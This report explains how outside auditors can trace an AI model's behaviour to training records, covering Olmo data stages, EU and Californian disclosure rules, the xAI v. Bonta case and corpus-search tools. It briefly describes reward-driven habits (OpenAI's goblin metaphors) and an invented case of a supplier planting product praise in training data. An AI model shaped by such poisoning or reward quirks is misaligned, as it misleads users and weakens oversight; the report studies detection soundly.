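# Tracing an AI model's behaviour to individual training records: what access allows, and its technical and legal limits

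## What training records are and the forms access to them can take

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one fragment at a time. Developers train the model rather than programming its answers as rules. They adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts an enormous amount of text well, then adjust the weights further using smaller sets of examples that show how it should respond. Each item used in training, such as a web page or a sample answer to a question, is a training record.

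When a model does something strange or harmful, regulators, court experts, academic researchers or evaluators hired by the developer may want to know whether something in its training data is responsible. In this report, "auditor" means any of these people, or anyone else outside the team that built the model. What an auditor can learn depends on the access the developer gives. Many developers publish only aggregate statistics, which are totals, shares and descriptions that show no single record. A few grant record-level access, which is permission to search, sample, read or compute on the records themselves.

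### What one record looks like at each stage

The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes the data used at every stage of developing its Olmo models, so they are a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent family in detail.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Each record at this stage is a document, such as a web page or the plain text of a scientific paper. The team chose these documents from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and repeated some of those it rated higher in quality, so the same document can appear several times. Two much shorter rounds followed, one weighted towards maths, code and general knowledge and one that mixed in very long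 documents.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with example answers, where each record is a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million of these records. Other AI models wrote most of the responses, and the team filtered them. Some prompts appear up to 16 times, each with a different solution.

Another kind of training record is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Olmo 3's preference data covered 200,000 prompts, with the better answer taken from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model of the same family. Ettinger and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 to imitate more of the strong model's answers made it worse, while pairing those answers with poor ones made it better. An auditor who read only the preferred answers would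 miss the difference between the two answers, which is what the model learned from.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Each record is a rollout, which consists of the prompt, the model's answer and its reward. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 105,000 prompts, and its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For maths, the reward was 1 if the result matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, another language model graded the answer between 0 and 1.

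Rollouts are harder to audit than web pages, example answers and preference pairs, which a developer can collect before training begins. Rollouts are generated during training, and each one changes the model that will write later ones. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) points out that this leaves no fixed dataset of the kind that most methods for tracing behaviour assume. The text of the rollouts may not be kept either. In a small experiment in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), the training logs held only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the original answer, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved copy of the model and study those instead.

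The stages differ enormously in size. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 22.4 terabytes of pretraining text for the earlier OLMo 2, but only 939,000 example answers, 378,000 preference records and 29,900 reinforcement-learning samples. A patient team could read a useful part of the post-training sets, but the pretraining text is too large for that.

### Causes of behaviour that are not records

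Some of what shapes a model, such as reward rules, never appears as an item in a dataset. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbots' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Users who had picked a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. Staff compared rollouts for the same task with and without creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

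The rollouts often mentioned goblins, but the scoring was the cause. The habit also appeared in answers outside the Nerdy setting, and a search of the example answers for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI thinks that reusing rollouts as example answers can spread such habits. A habit that began with a scoring rule can therefore end up in ordinary records, and an auditor who finds those records has found one of its causes but not its origin.

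The final dataset does not show what filters removed. The Olmo 3 team filtered out example answers that mentioned other AI developers, repeated themselves too much, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Finding out what was removed requires the filter's code or the data from before filtering.

A model's behaviour also depends on how the developer uses the data. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a hiring system, where the same dataset can produce a model that discriminates by race or gender or one that does not, depending on the developer's choices. They therefore conclude that training data alone would not let an auditor check whether a system meets a given standard, though they still value the data as evidence of how much care a company took. This is a strong objection to relying on records alone, but a much weaker one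 to using them together with the model.

### Three questions an auditor may ask

Requests for "transparency" tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

An auditor might want to know what the data contain, such as the share of text in Swahili, or whether the medical records used to train a diagnostic tool resemble the patients it will serve. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches common policy aims to the least disclosure that would serve them. Documentation is enough to learn whether a dataset includes any personal information, but judging whether the data are representative takes a large random sample or the whole set.

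Another question is whether the training data include a particular item. A novelist might ask this about a book, and a private citizen about their own name. Evaluators ask it about exam questions, because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

The hardest question is which records caused a behaviour. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, treat this as a counterfactual question about how the behaviour would change if one or more records were removed from the training data or added to it. Finding a text in the data does not show that it caused the behaviour, because the model might have behaved the same way without it. Resemblance does not show this either. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments on image models in which one method picked training images that looked more like the test image than those picked by a method built on retraining, but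 predicted the effect of removing images less well.

### The forms of access

Aggregate statistics are the least detailed form, and the public summaries that EU and Californian law require are mostly of this kind. Developers leave out much of even this information. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 releases of models that anyone can download against 24 disclosure criteria for pretraining, and the average release met 8.9. The criterion for size was met by 37 releases, but only three met the one for the mix of subject areas and two the one for the mix of languages. Disclosure can also shrink over time. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion drawn from each, but the later Llama reports that Islam and Zaman examined contain no equivalent.

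A list of datasets gives an auditor more, but its usefulness depends on whether the auditor can obtain them. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists every dataset it used, with versions and licences, and all of them can be downloaded, which is close to providing the records themselves. By contrast, Islam and Zaman note that naming Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, does not show which pages the developer selected or how it altered them. In Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), Yacine Jernite describes an intermediate case, in which Google first released its C4 web dataset as a script that rebuilds it. This is adequate for anyone with enough computing power.

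A membership check takes a text and returns yes or no for whether it is in the training data. Shen and colleagues note that it works best for long, distinctive passages, since common phrases appear almost everywhere. They add that looser versions accept keywords or near matches. When they wrote in January 2026, no policy required developers to offer membership checks. A "no" is hard to verify without seeing the data.

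A random sample lets the auditor read actual records and, if the auditor draws it, estimate properties of the whole dataset. A few records that the developer picked show little more than the data's format.

Full search lets the auditor query every record. Jernite's example is the search tool for ROOTS, the training text of the open model BLOOM, which returns snippets with sensitive details blacked out. For commercial models, full search remains mostly a proposal. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort what developers could tell outside evaluators into three levels. The lowest includes the topics and websites that the developer excluded. The middle level adds the proportion of material with dangerous uses. They include "controlled querying of datasets" only at the highest level, where they also see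 the greatest risk of leaking methods that competitors could copy.

The most demanding form of access is permission to run computations on all the training records, together with the model's weights and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. An auditor needs this access to estimate how much each record contributed to a behaviour, which is called training-data attribution, and, more directly, to remove suspect records and retrain the model. The auditor does not need a copy of the records or the model, since the computations can run on the developer's machines.

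### One invented case

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can test whether tampered training data caused this behaviour. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and prompts but no training data. A regulator sees only the outputs and must reason from the behaviour of a stand-in model, with much lower confidence.

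Suppose a chatbot recommends Norvane, a fictional kettle brand, in nine out of ten answers about kitchen equipment. It was trained on 2 billion web pages and 1 million example answers. The chatbot's auditor does not yet know that 3,000 of the pages mention Norvane, or that one supplier slipped praise for it into 400 of the example answers.

| Form of access | What is in the data? | Is this item in it? | Which items caused the recommendations? |
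|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Totals, and a share for "shopping" | No answer | No answer |
| List of datasets | Adds the supplier's name | Only if the auditor can download the set | At most a suspect |
| Membership check | No answer | Yes, for a Norvane brochure the auditor already holds | No answer |
| Random sample of 10,000 from each set | Good estimates of broad shares | Only by luck | A few suspects from the example answers |
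| Full search | Every mention of Norvane | Yes | All the suspects that name the brand |
| Computing on records, weights and checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Often, by retraining |

The sample of example answers should contain about four that praise Norvane, and the chance of drawing none is (1 − 0.0004)^10,000, or roughly 2%. The expected number in the sample of web pages is 0.015, so the auditor will almost certainly find none there.

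Full search finds the 3,000 pages and the 400 answers, and the answers look like the cause. To test this, the auditor takes the checkpoint saved just before the example answers were added and repeats post-training without those 400. If recommendations fall from nine in ten to one in twenty, the answers were necessary and the web pages alone were not enough. Testing whether the pages helped at all takes more computing, because it means repeating pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter rounds after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, compared with about 9 days for post-training.

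If the recommendations stay at nine in ten, the auditor still has to consider the web pages, any preference pairs, and a possible reward rule that scores answers higher when they name a specific product. Searching for "Norvane" would not find that rule.

Developers resist opening their systems because doing so can expose trade secrets and personal information, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They also resist because published training data can bring legal claims over how they collected it, Cheng and colleagues add. Auditors press for records because it is extremely hard to check a developer's description of its data from the finished model alone, as Shen and colleagues explain.

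## What the public summaries required by law contain

Two laws now require AI developers to publicly describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models offered in the EU, such as those behind chatbots, and California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems available to Californians. Developers can comply with both without showing anyone an individual training record. Most auditors still have to start with the public summary, because for many commercial models it is the only account of the data that the law requires the developer to publish.

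### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form that developers must fill in. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. Open-source models are not exempt. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, and a developer that continues training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

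The form opens with the developer's name, the model's name and any existing model on which it builds. The developer then ticks a size band for each type of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion, and those for audio and video at 10,000 hours and 1 million hours. The bands are so wide that Olmo 3 would share one with a model trained on a few billion tokens. The developer also describes the kinds of content, the languages and the latest date of collection, but does not have to state how much of the data came from each source.

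The longest part of the form covers sources, under these headings:

- Public datasets that anyone can download free of charge, including snapshots of Common Crawl. The developer must name and link the "large" ones, and explain how it chose parts of a dataset if it did not use the whole.
- Datasets licensed from rightsholders. The developer answers yes or no and ticks the type of data, but does not name the licensors.
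- Other private datasets, such as those bought from data brokers. The developer names them only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- Web pages that the developer crawled itself. The developer gives the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the months of collection, the kinds of website, and a list of the largest domains.
- User data. The developer says whether it trained on chats with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
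- Synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generated. The developer names the models if they are on the market and describes them if they are not.
- Anything else, such as scanned books or answers written by hired staff, in a short narrative.

A developer must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that the developer used. At most 33 text datasets can qualify, and a developer that drew equally on 50 would have none to name. Post-training datasets, which do most to shape how a model answers, will rarely be named because they are so small. For OLMo 2, 3% of the pretraining text is about 670 gigabytes, so the example answers used in post-training would have to average about 700 kilobytes each, longer than most novels, to reach the threshold.

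A developer must also list the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled 20 million domains would have to publish 2 million names, and a newspaper could search the list for its own. A novelist's personal site would probably be too small to appear. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask about domains not on the list. The list also leaves out any site whose pages reached the model only through Common Crawl, because another organisation did the crawling.

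The last two questions on the form, about data processing, cover how the developer respected website owners' opt-outs from data mining under EU copyright law and how it removed illegal content.

The European Commission says these limits balance transparency with the protection of trade secrets. It considers that requiring developers to list individual works would go beyond a "summary". It intends the summaries mainly for copyright holders and people exercising data protection rights, and then for companies that build on the model, researchers, and competitors. The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether a particular work is in the data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

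### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before each release or substantial modification. The summary must cover twelve topics, which overlap only partly with those in the European form. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security or defence systems available only to federal bodies.

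| AB 2013 topic | Nearest field in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the largest crawled domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | Three size bands for each type of data |
| 4. Types of data points, or types of labels | General description of the content |
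| 5. Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain | None directly; measures for respecting copyright opt-outs |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes or no on private datasets, with the type of data |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | None directly; yes or no on user data |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups without identifying anyone | None |
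| 9. Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data | How it chose parts of large public datasets; removal of illegal content |
| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still is | Latest collection date; crawling period |
| 11. When it first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes or no, plus the models that generated it |

Half of the topics in California's law begin with "whether", so a developer can argue that a yes or no is enough. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced the stricter "description of each dataset" in an earlier version of the bill with the "high-level summary" because a detailed account might let competitors work out which data a developer had selected. The firm still doubts that a single summary covering all datasets satisfies the statute, since a bare list of sources does not show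 who supplied which dataset.

Large developers have taken the looser reading. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a single text. It groups the data into public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total as "trillions of tokens". The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared this summary with Anthropic's Californian disclosure and found Anthropic's more structured, with an explanation for each topic, but found that neither company had identified a specific dataset. Goodwin expects smaller developers to model their own summaries on these two.

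### What Anthropic published about Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, filed under the European law, is longer and better shows what a large developer discloses when it has a form to fill in. It lists 23 July 2026 as the date the model reached the EU market.

Anthropic selects the top band for text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and for images (more than 1 billion), and reports no audio or video. The text includes code, mathematics, synthetic text, "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", and prose in many languages, from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton. Anthropic does not give the share of each language.

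Anthropic's answers are less detailed where the Commission asks for names. For large public datasets, Anthropic gives Common Crawl and refers to specialised datasets on "platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace", two websites that host millions of code projects and datasets. It provides no links and does not say which snapshots of Common Crawl it used or how it selected pages from them. For the largest crawled domains, it lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and adds that top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net" are included. The Commission's example of what to list is "example.com", whereas a top-level domain is only the ending of a web address, and ".com" covers a large part of the web. For synthetic data, Anthropic mentions language models and speech-to-text models, among others, but names none of them.

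Anthropic gives more detail in other fields of its summary. It names its crawler, ClaudeBot, which it says collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. It discloses that it trained on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed this or sent feedback, and on data from employees' use of internal models. It also says some of the data came from "acquired physical texts".

The summary gives an auditor a rough inventory of the data. It shows that the data include user conversations and that Breton is among the languages, but not how much Breton there is or whether the material on any subject is representative. More careful answers would not have changed that, because the form has no field for proportions.

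Anthropic could have disclosed more about whether a particular item is in its training data. If it had published a list of domains, the owner of a large website could have checked whether the site was on it. Without one, the owner can search the site's server logs for visits from ClaudeBot. Those would prove that Anthropic collected pages from the site, but it may have filtered them out before training. Someone who finds a page in one snapshot of Common Crawl cannot tell whether Anthropic used that snapshot. A novelist can learn that Anthropic trained on printed texts, but not which ones.

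The summary gives almost no information about which records caused a behaviour. If the fictional Norvane chatbot had come with a summary like this, the auditor would not have found the supplier behind the planted answers. In its form, Anthropic confirms only that private datasets from third parties exist, covering "diverse domains and content types", and the Commission does not require a supplier's name unless the arrangement is already public. No field covers reward rules like the one behind OpenAI's goblins. The field on synthetic data comes closest to helping. If a developer named the model that generated its example answers, an auditor could test whether that model shows the same odd behaviour.

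### How independent graders rate the summaries

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grade these summaries using a method they developed with a colleague at Mozilla. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes 242 checks, of which 46 concern crawled data and 14 concern user data. The checks produce two grades. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility with how well the intended readers can understand the document, and is meant to capture whether a rightsholder or citizen could act on it.

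The grades are based on the document alone, so graders can catch a contradiction or a dead link but cannot check a developer's description against its data. The Lab's stated aim is to push developers towards fuller disclosure, and it reads the AI Act strictly. The AI Office has not endorsed its grades.

When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found five summaries, none from a major developer. The latest version of the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page counts 80 and grades 64 of them. A selection shows the spread:

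| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
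| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Only 11 of the 64 earned an A or B of any kind for usefulness, and 27 earned a D+ or worse. Most of the best grades went to projects that publish their datasets anyway, such as Apertus, so naming the datasets in a summary reveals nothing new. Open datasets don't fully explain the high grades, though, because Bria AI, which sells image generation, got an A+ for the usefulness of both its summaries. The large developers' grades cluster near the bottom, which suggests that they have settled on a similar reading of what they must disclose.

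The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) explains the Lab's low marks. It reports that most developers that mentioned Common Crawl omitted the version, and that none said which specific websites it had crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the Lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary that would help settle the dispute. Some developers, including Mistral, left out the name of their crawler, which a site owner needs in order to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure against illegal content, so a reader cannot tell whether it did. Google used one document for a family of models that, in the Lab's view, it had trained in significantly different ways.

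Many summaries were also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab came across some by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation. This is a reason for caution about what the Lab calls its preliminary list of 46 models without a summary, which includes Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab may have missed some summaries, and the Commission lets one document cover several models if the content would be identical. The Lab acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might not need its own summary if OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

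The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. They had to provide summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine on the same scale as for a missing summary, and the AI Office can also evaluate the model or, in serious cases, restrict its sale in the EU. No fine or corrective order appears to have followed by early December, and the AI Accountability Lab still describes the investigation as open. The requests do not test the quality of existing summaries, and the AI Office has not yet publicly decided whether ".com" is an acceptable answer to a question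 about domain names.

### xAI v. Bonta

In California, the dispute is about whether the state may require a summary at all. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which develops the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, the law that requires the summary. In January 2026 it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

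xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rests partly on property rights. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property. xAI argues that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers might use the obvious court websites, and one that also found less obvious sources would have an advantage until a rival read about them. Since a secret is worth nothing once it is out, xAI argues, forced publication takes the whole of the property. It adds that it began investing in datasets in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and that the law has no procedure for marking an answer as confidential.

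xAI also objects that AB 2013 compels speech. The First Amendment protects a speaker's right to stay silent, including about facts, and xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which few laws survive. It argues that the law dictates the content of its speech and favours some developers by exempting security, aviation and defence systems. It also cites a legislative analysis that describes the law as a way to identify and reduce bias, and infers that California wants to influence models' output. It contends that consumers learn far more from test results than from a list of datasets.

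xAI's remaining claim is that the law is too vague. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot know whether a high-level summary should run to "100 words or 100 pages".

These claims are in tension, because a vaguer duty is easier to meet without revealing a secret. xAI has already posted a short disclosure that it says reveals none, but it fears the state will one day call that disclosure inadequate. The First Amendment argument also has a weakness. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, doubts that exempting systems by purpose amounts to viewpoint discrimination, and notes that the statute does not require any reporting on bias.

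California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product and so count as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more freely. In its appeal brief, as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state argues that the information will help consumers choose between models and calls this "classic commercial speech". It also says that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The summaries published so far weaken the state's argument about consumers, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's name no datasets and could hardly help anyone choose between the two companies. They would also be of little use to a rival trying to copy either company.

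Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own datasets differed from those of its competitors. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of prevailing.

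xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The free-speech organisation behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief on California's side, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that put accurate information about commercial products before the public. In its own reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

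Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Holland & Knight's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about their own business. It held that two other requirements were probably unconstitutional because they compel speech on politically fraught subjects. The size and sources of a company's datasets look more like its own emissions than like an opinion on climate risk. That helps explain why xAI emphasizes bias so heavily, the politically contested subject in its case.

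*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited the court's recent rulings on climate and drug-price disclosure. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends, according to Popular AI.

The court had published no decision by 28 November and does not appear to have ruled in the first days of December. The law stays in force during the appeal, which concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over. Other states are watching because legal experts worry that a broad ruling on compelled speech could undermine AI disclosure laws across the country, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports.

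## Finding records by search, matching and sampling

Auditors with record-level access still have to find the relevant records among billions. If they know a phrase to look for, they can search for it. If they have only the model's answer, they can search the training data for passages from it. If they have neither, they can read a random sample and hope the problem is common enough to appear in it.

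### Making a corpus searchable

A computer that read trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would be far too slow, so search tools sort the text in advance. Infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues describe in *Infini-gram* (2024), does this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, so a text has as many suffixes as words. The suffix array lists their starting positions in dictionary order. For the seven-word text "the kettle boils and the kettle sings", it looks like this:

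| Place in the list | Position of first word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the kettle sings |
| 2 | 3 | boils and the kettle sings |
| 3 | 2 | kettle boils and the kettle sings |
| 4 | 6 | kettle sings |
| 5 | 7 | sings |
| 6 | 1 | the kettle boils and the kettle sings |
| 7 | 5 | the kettle sings |

Suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the sorted list. To count "the kettle", the computer finds the first and last entries that begin with it, 6 and 7, which gives a count of two. The text positions listed beside those entries, 1 and 5, are used to find the documents that contain the phrase. To find the entries, the computer opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens, and doubling the text adds only one more.

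Infini-gram works on the same principle but sorts tokens by their numerical codes instead of alphabetically. It stores two bytes for each token and five for each entry in the list. For RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. The index stays on disk and needs no graphics processors. Liu and colleagues made 5 trillion tokens searchable by combining the indexes of several open datasets.

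With an index like this, checking whether the training data contains a distinctive sentence from a novel takes one lookup. Building the index would be a small expense for any company that can train a large model.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase that the user chooses. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on infini-gram, also led this project at the Allen Institute for AI. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain, the tool searches the full training data of the OLMo 2 model that it traces, including the post-training sets. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

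1. It finds the longest matches. For each token in the answer, it looks up everything from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains such a long passage, but the passage would have a definite place in the sorted list, and one of its two neighbours there shares the longest possible opening with it. A single lookup therefore gives the longest match that starts at that token. The tool discards matches that lie inside longer ones, run on into another sentence or cut a word in half.
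2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens in the training data, so long passages with unusual words come first.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores how many words a document shares with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight.

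The first three steps, which need the most computing, took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 real conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. When the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 American maths competition, the tool found one line of the calculation, word for word, in the post-training data.

Many of the documents it displays are less useful. Liu and colleagues had another language model grade them, after checking that its grades mostly agreed with a human expert's. It rated 63% of the documents ranked first, and 55% of those ranked in the top five, as relevant to the conversation.

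The limit of 10 documents per match also matters to an auditor. In the invented Norvane case, 3,000 web pages and 400 planted example answers mention the kettle brand. If the brand name were the only text that matched, 10 documents drawn at random from the 3,400 would miss all the planted answers about 29% of the time. An auditor would want the full list of matches, sorted by training stage, which the underlying index can provide.

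### Larger indexes and looser matching

The Allen Institute has since connected OLMoTrace to Olmo 3, according to its announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Other teams have made indexes smaller, extended them to more languages, or allowed inexact matches.

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compress the text and its index together to 44% of the original text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that the whole of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Compression makes searching slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a very long one took 25 seconds in the largest collection.

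Xu and colleagues used the index to look for test questions that had leaked into web text. They checked 24 tests that developers use to compare models and found a significant number of leaked questions in 12 of them. The worst affected was SQuAD, a reading test, with 40% of its questions leaked.

The team behind Apertus, the Swiss open model, indexed its training data with Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search program. Searches can tolerate misspellings, combine conditions and allow gaps between words, so "climate change" can also match "climate and change". Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, report that the indexing, including trial runs, used less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a text is absent from the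 training data.

SoftMatcha 2 (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also accepts different words with similar meanings. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar lists. The number of possible variants of a phrase grows very quickly with its length, so the tool builds them one word at a time and drops any that never occur in the corpus. For "olympics gold medal", it begins with the words closest to "olympics", keeps those that appear in the corpus, and only then tries words like "gold" after them.

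| Tool | Text indexed | Size of index | Time to search | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens (RedPajama) | About 10 TB | Under 0.02 seconds on average to count a phrase | Exact matches |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB | Up to 0.4 seconds to count a short phrase, up to 25 for a very long one | Exact matches |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens (FineWeb-Edu) | 21.6 TB, including the text | Under 0.28 seconds for 95% of searches | Similar, missing or added words |

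Yoneda and colleagues tested how much the looser matching adds by searching for 2,564 questions from seven tests. Exact matching flagged 338 as leaked. SoftMatcha 2 flagged another 36, and the team read these and confirmed 29. One confirmed leak was a maths question that appeared in the corpus with different numbers, followed by its solution. The small gain suggests that exact search finds most leaked test questions, though deliberately reworded text is harder to find.

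### Why a match does not show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace displays as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. One of their examples is a sentence about the Space Needle in Seattle. Several training documents contain it word for word, so removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compares textual similarity, measured with BM25, with influence scores, which estimate how much each document changed the model's answer. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of six small models and ranked the same 100,000 training documents by both measures. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents.

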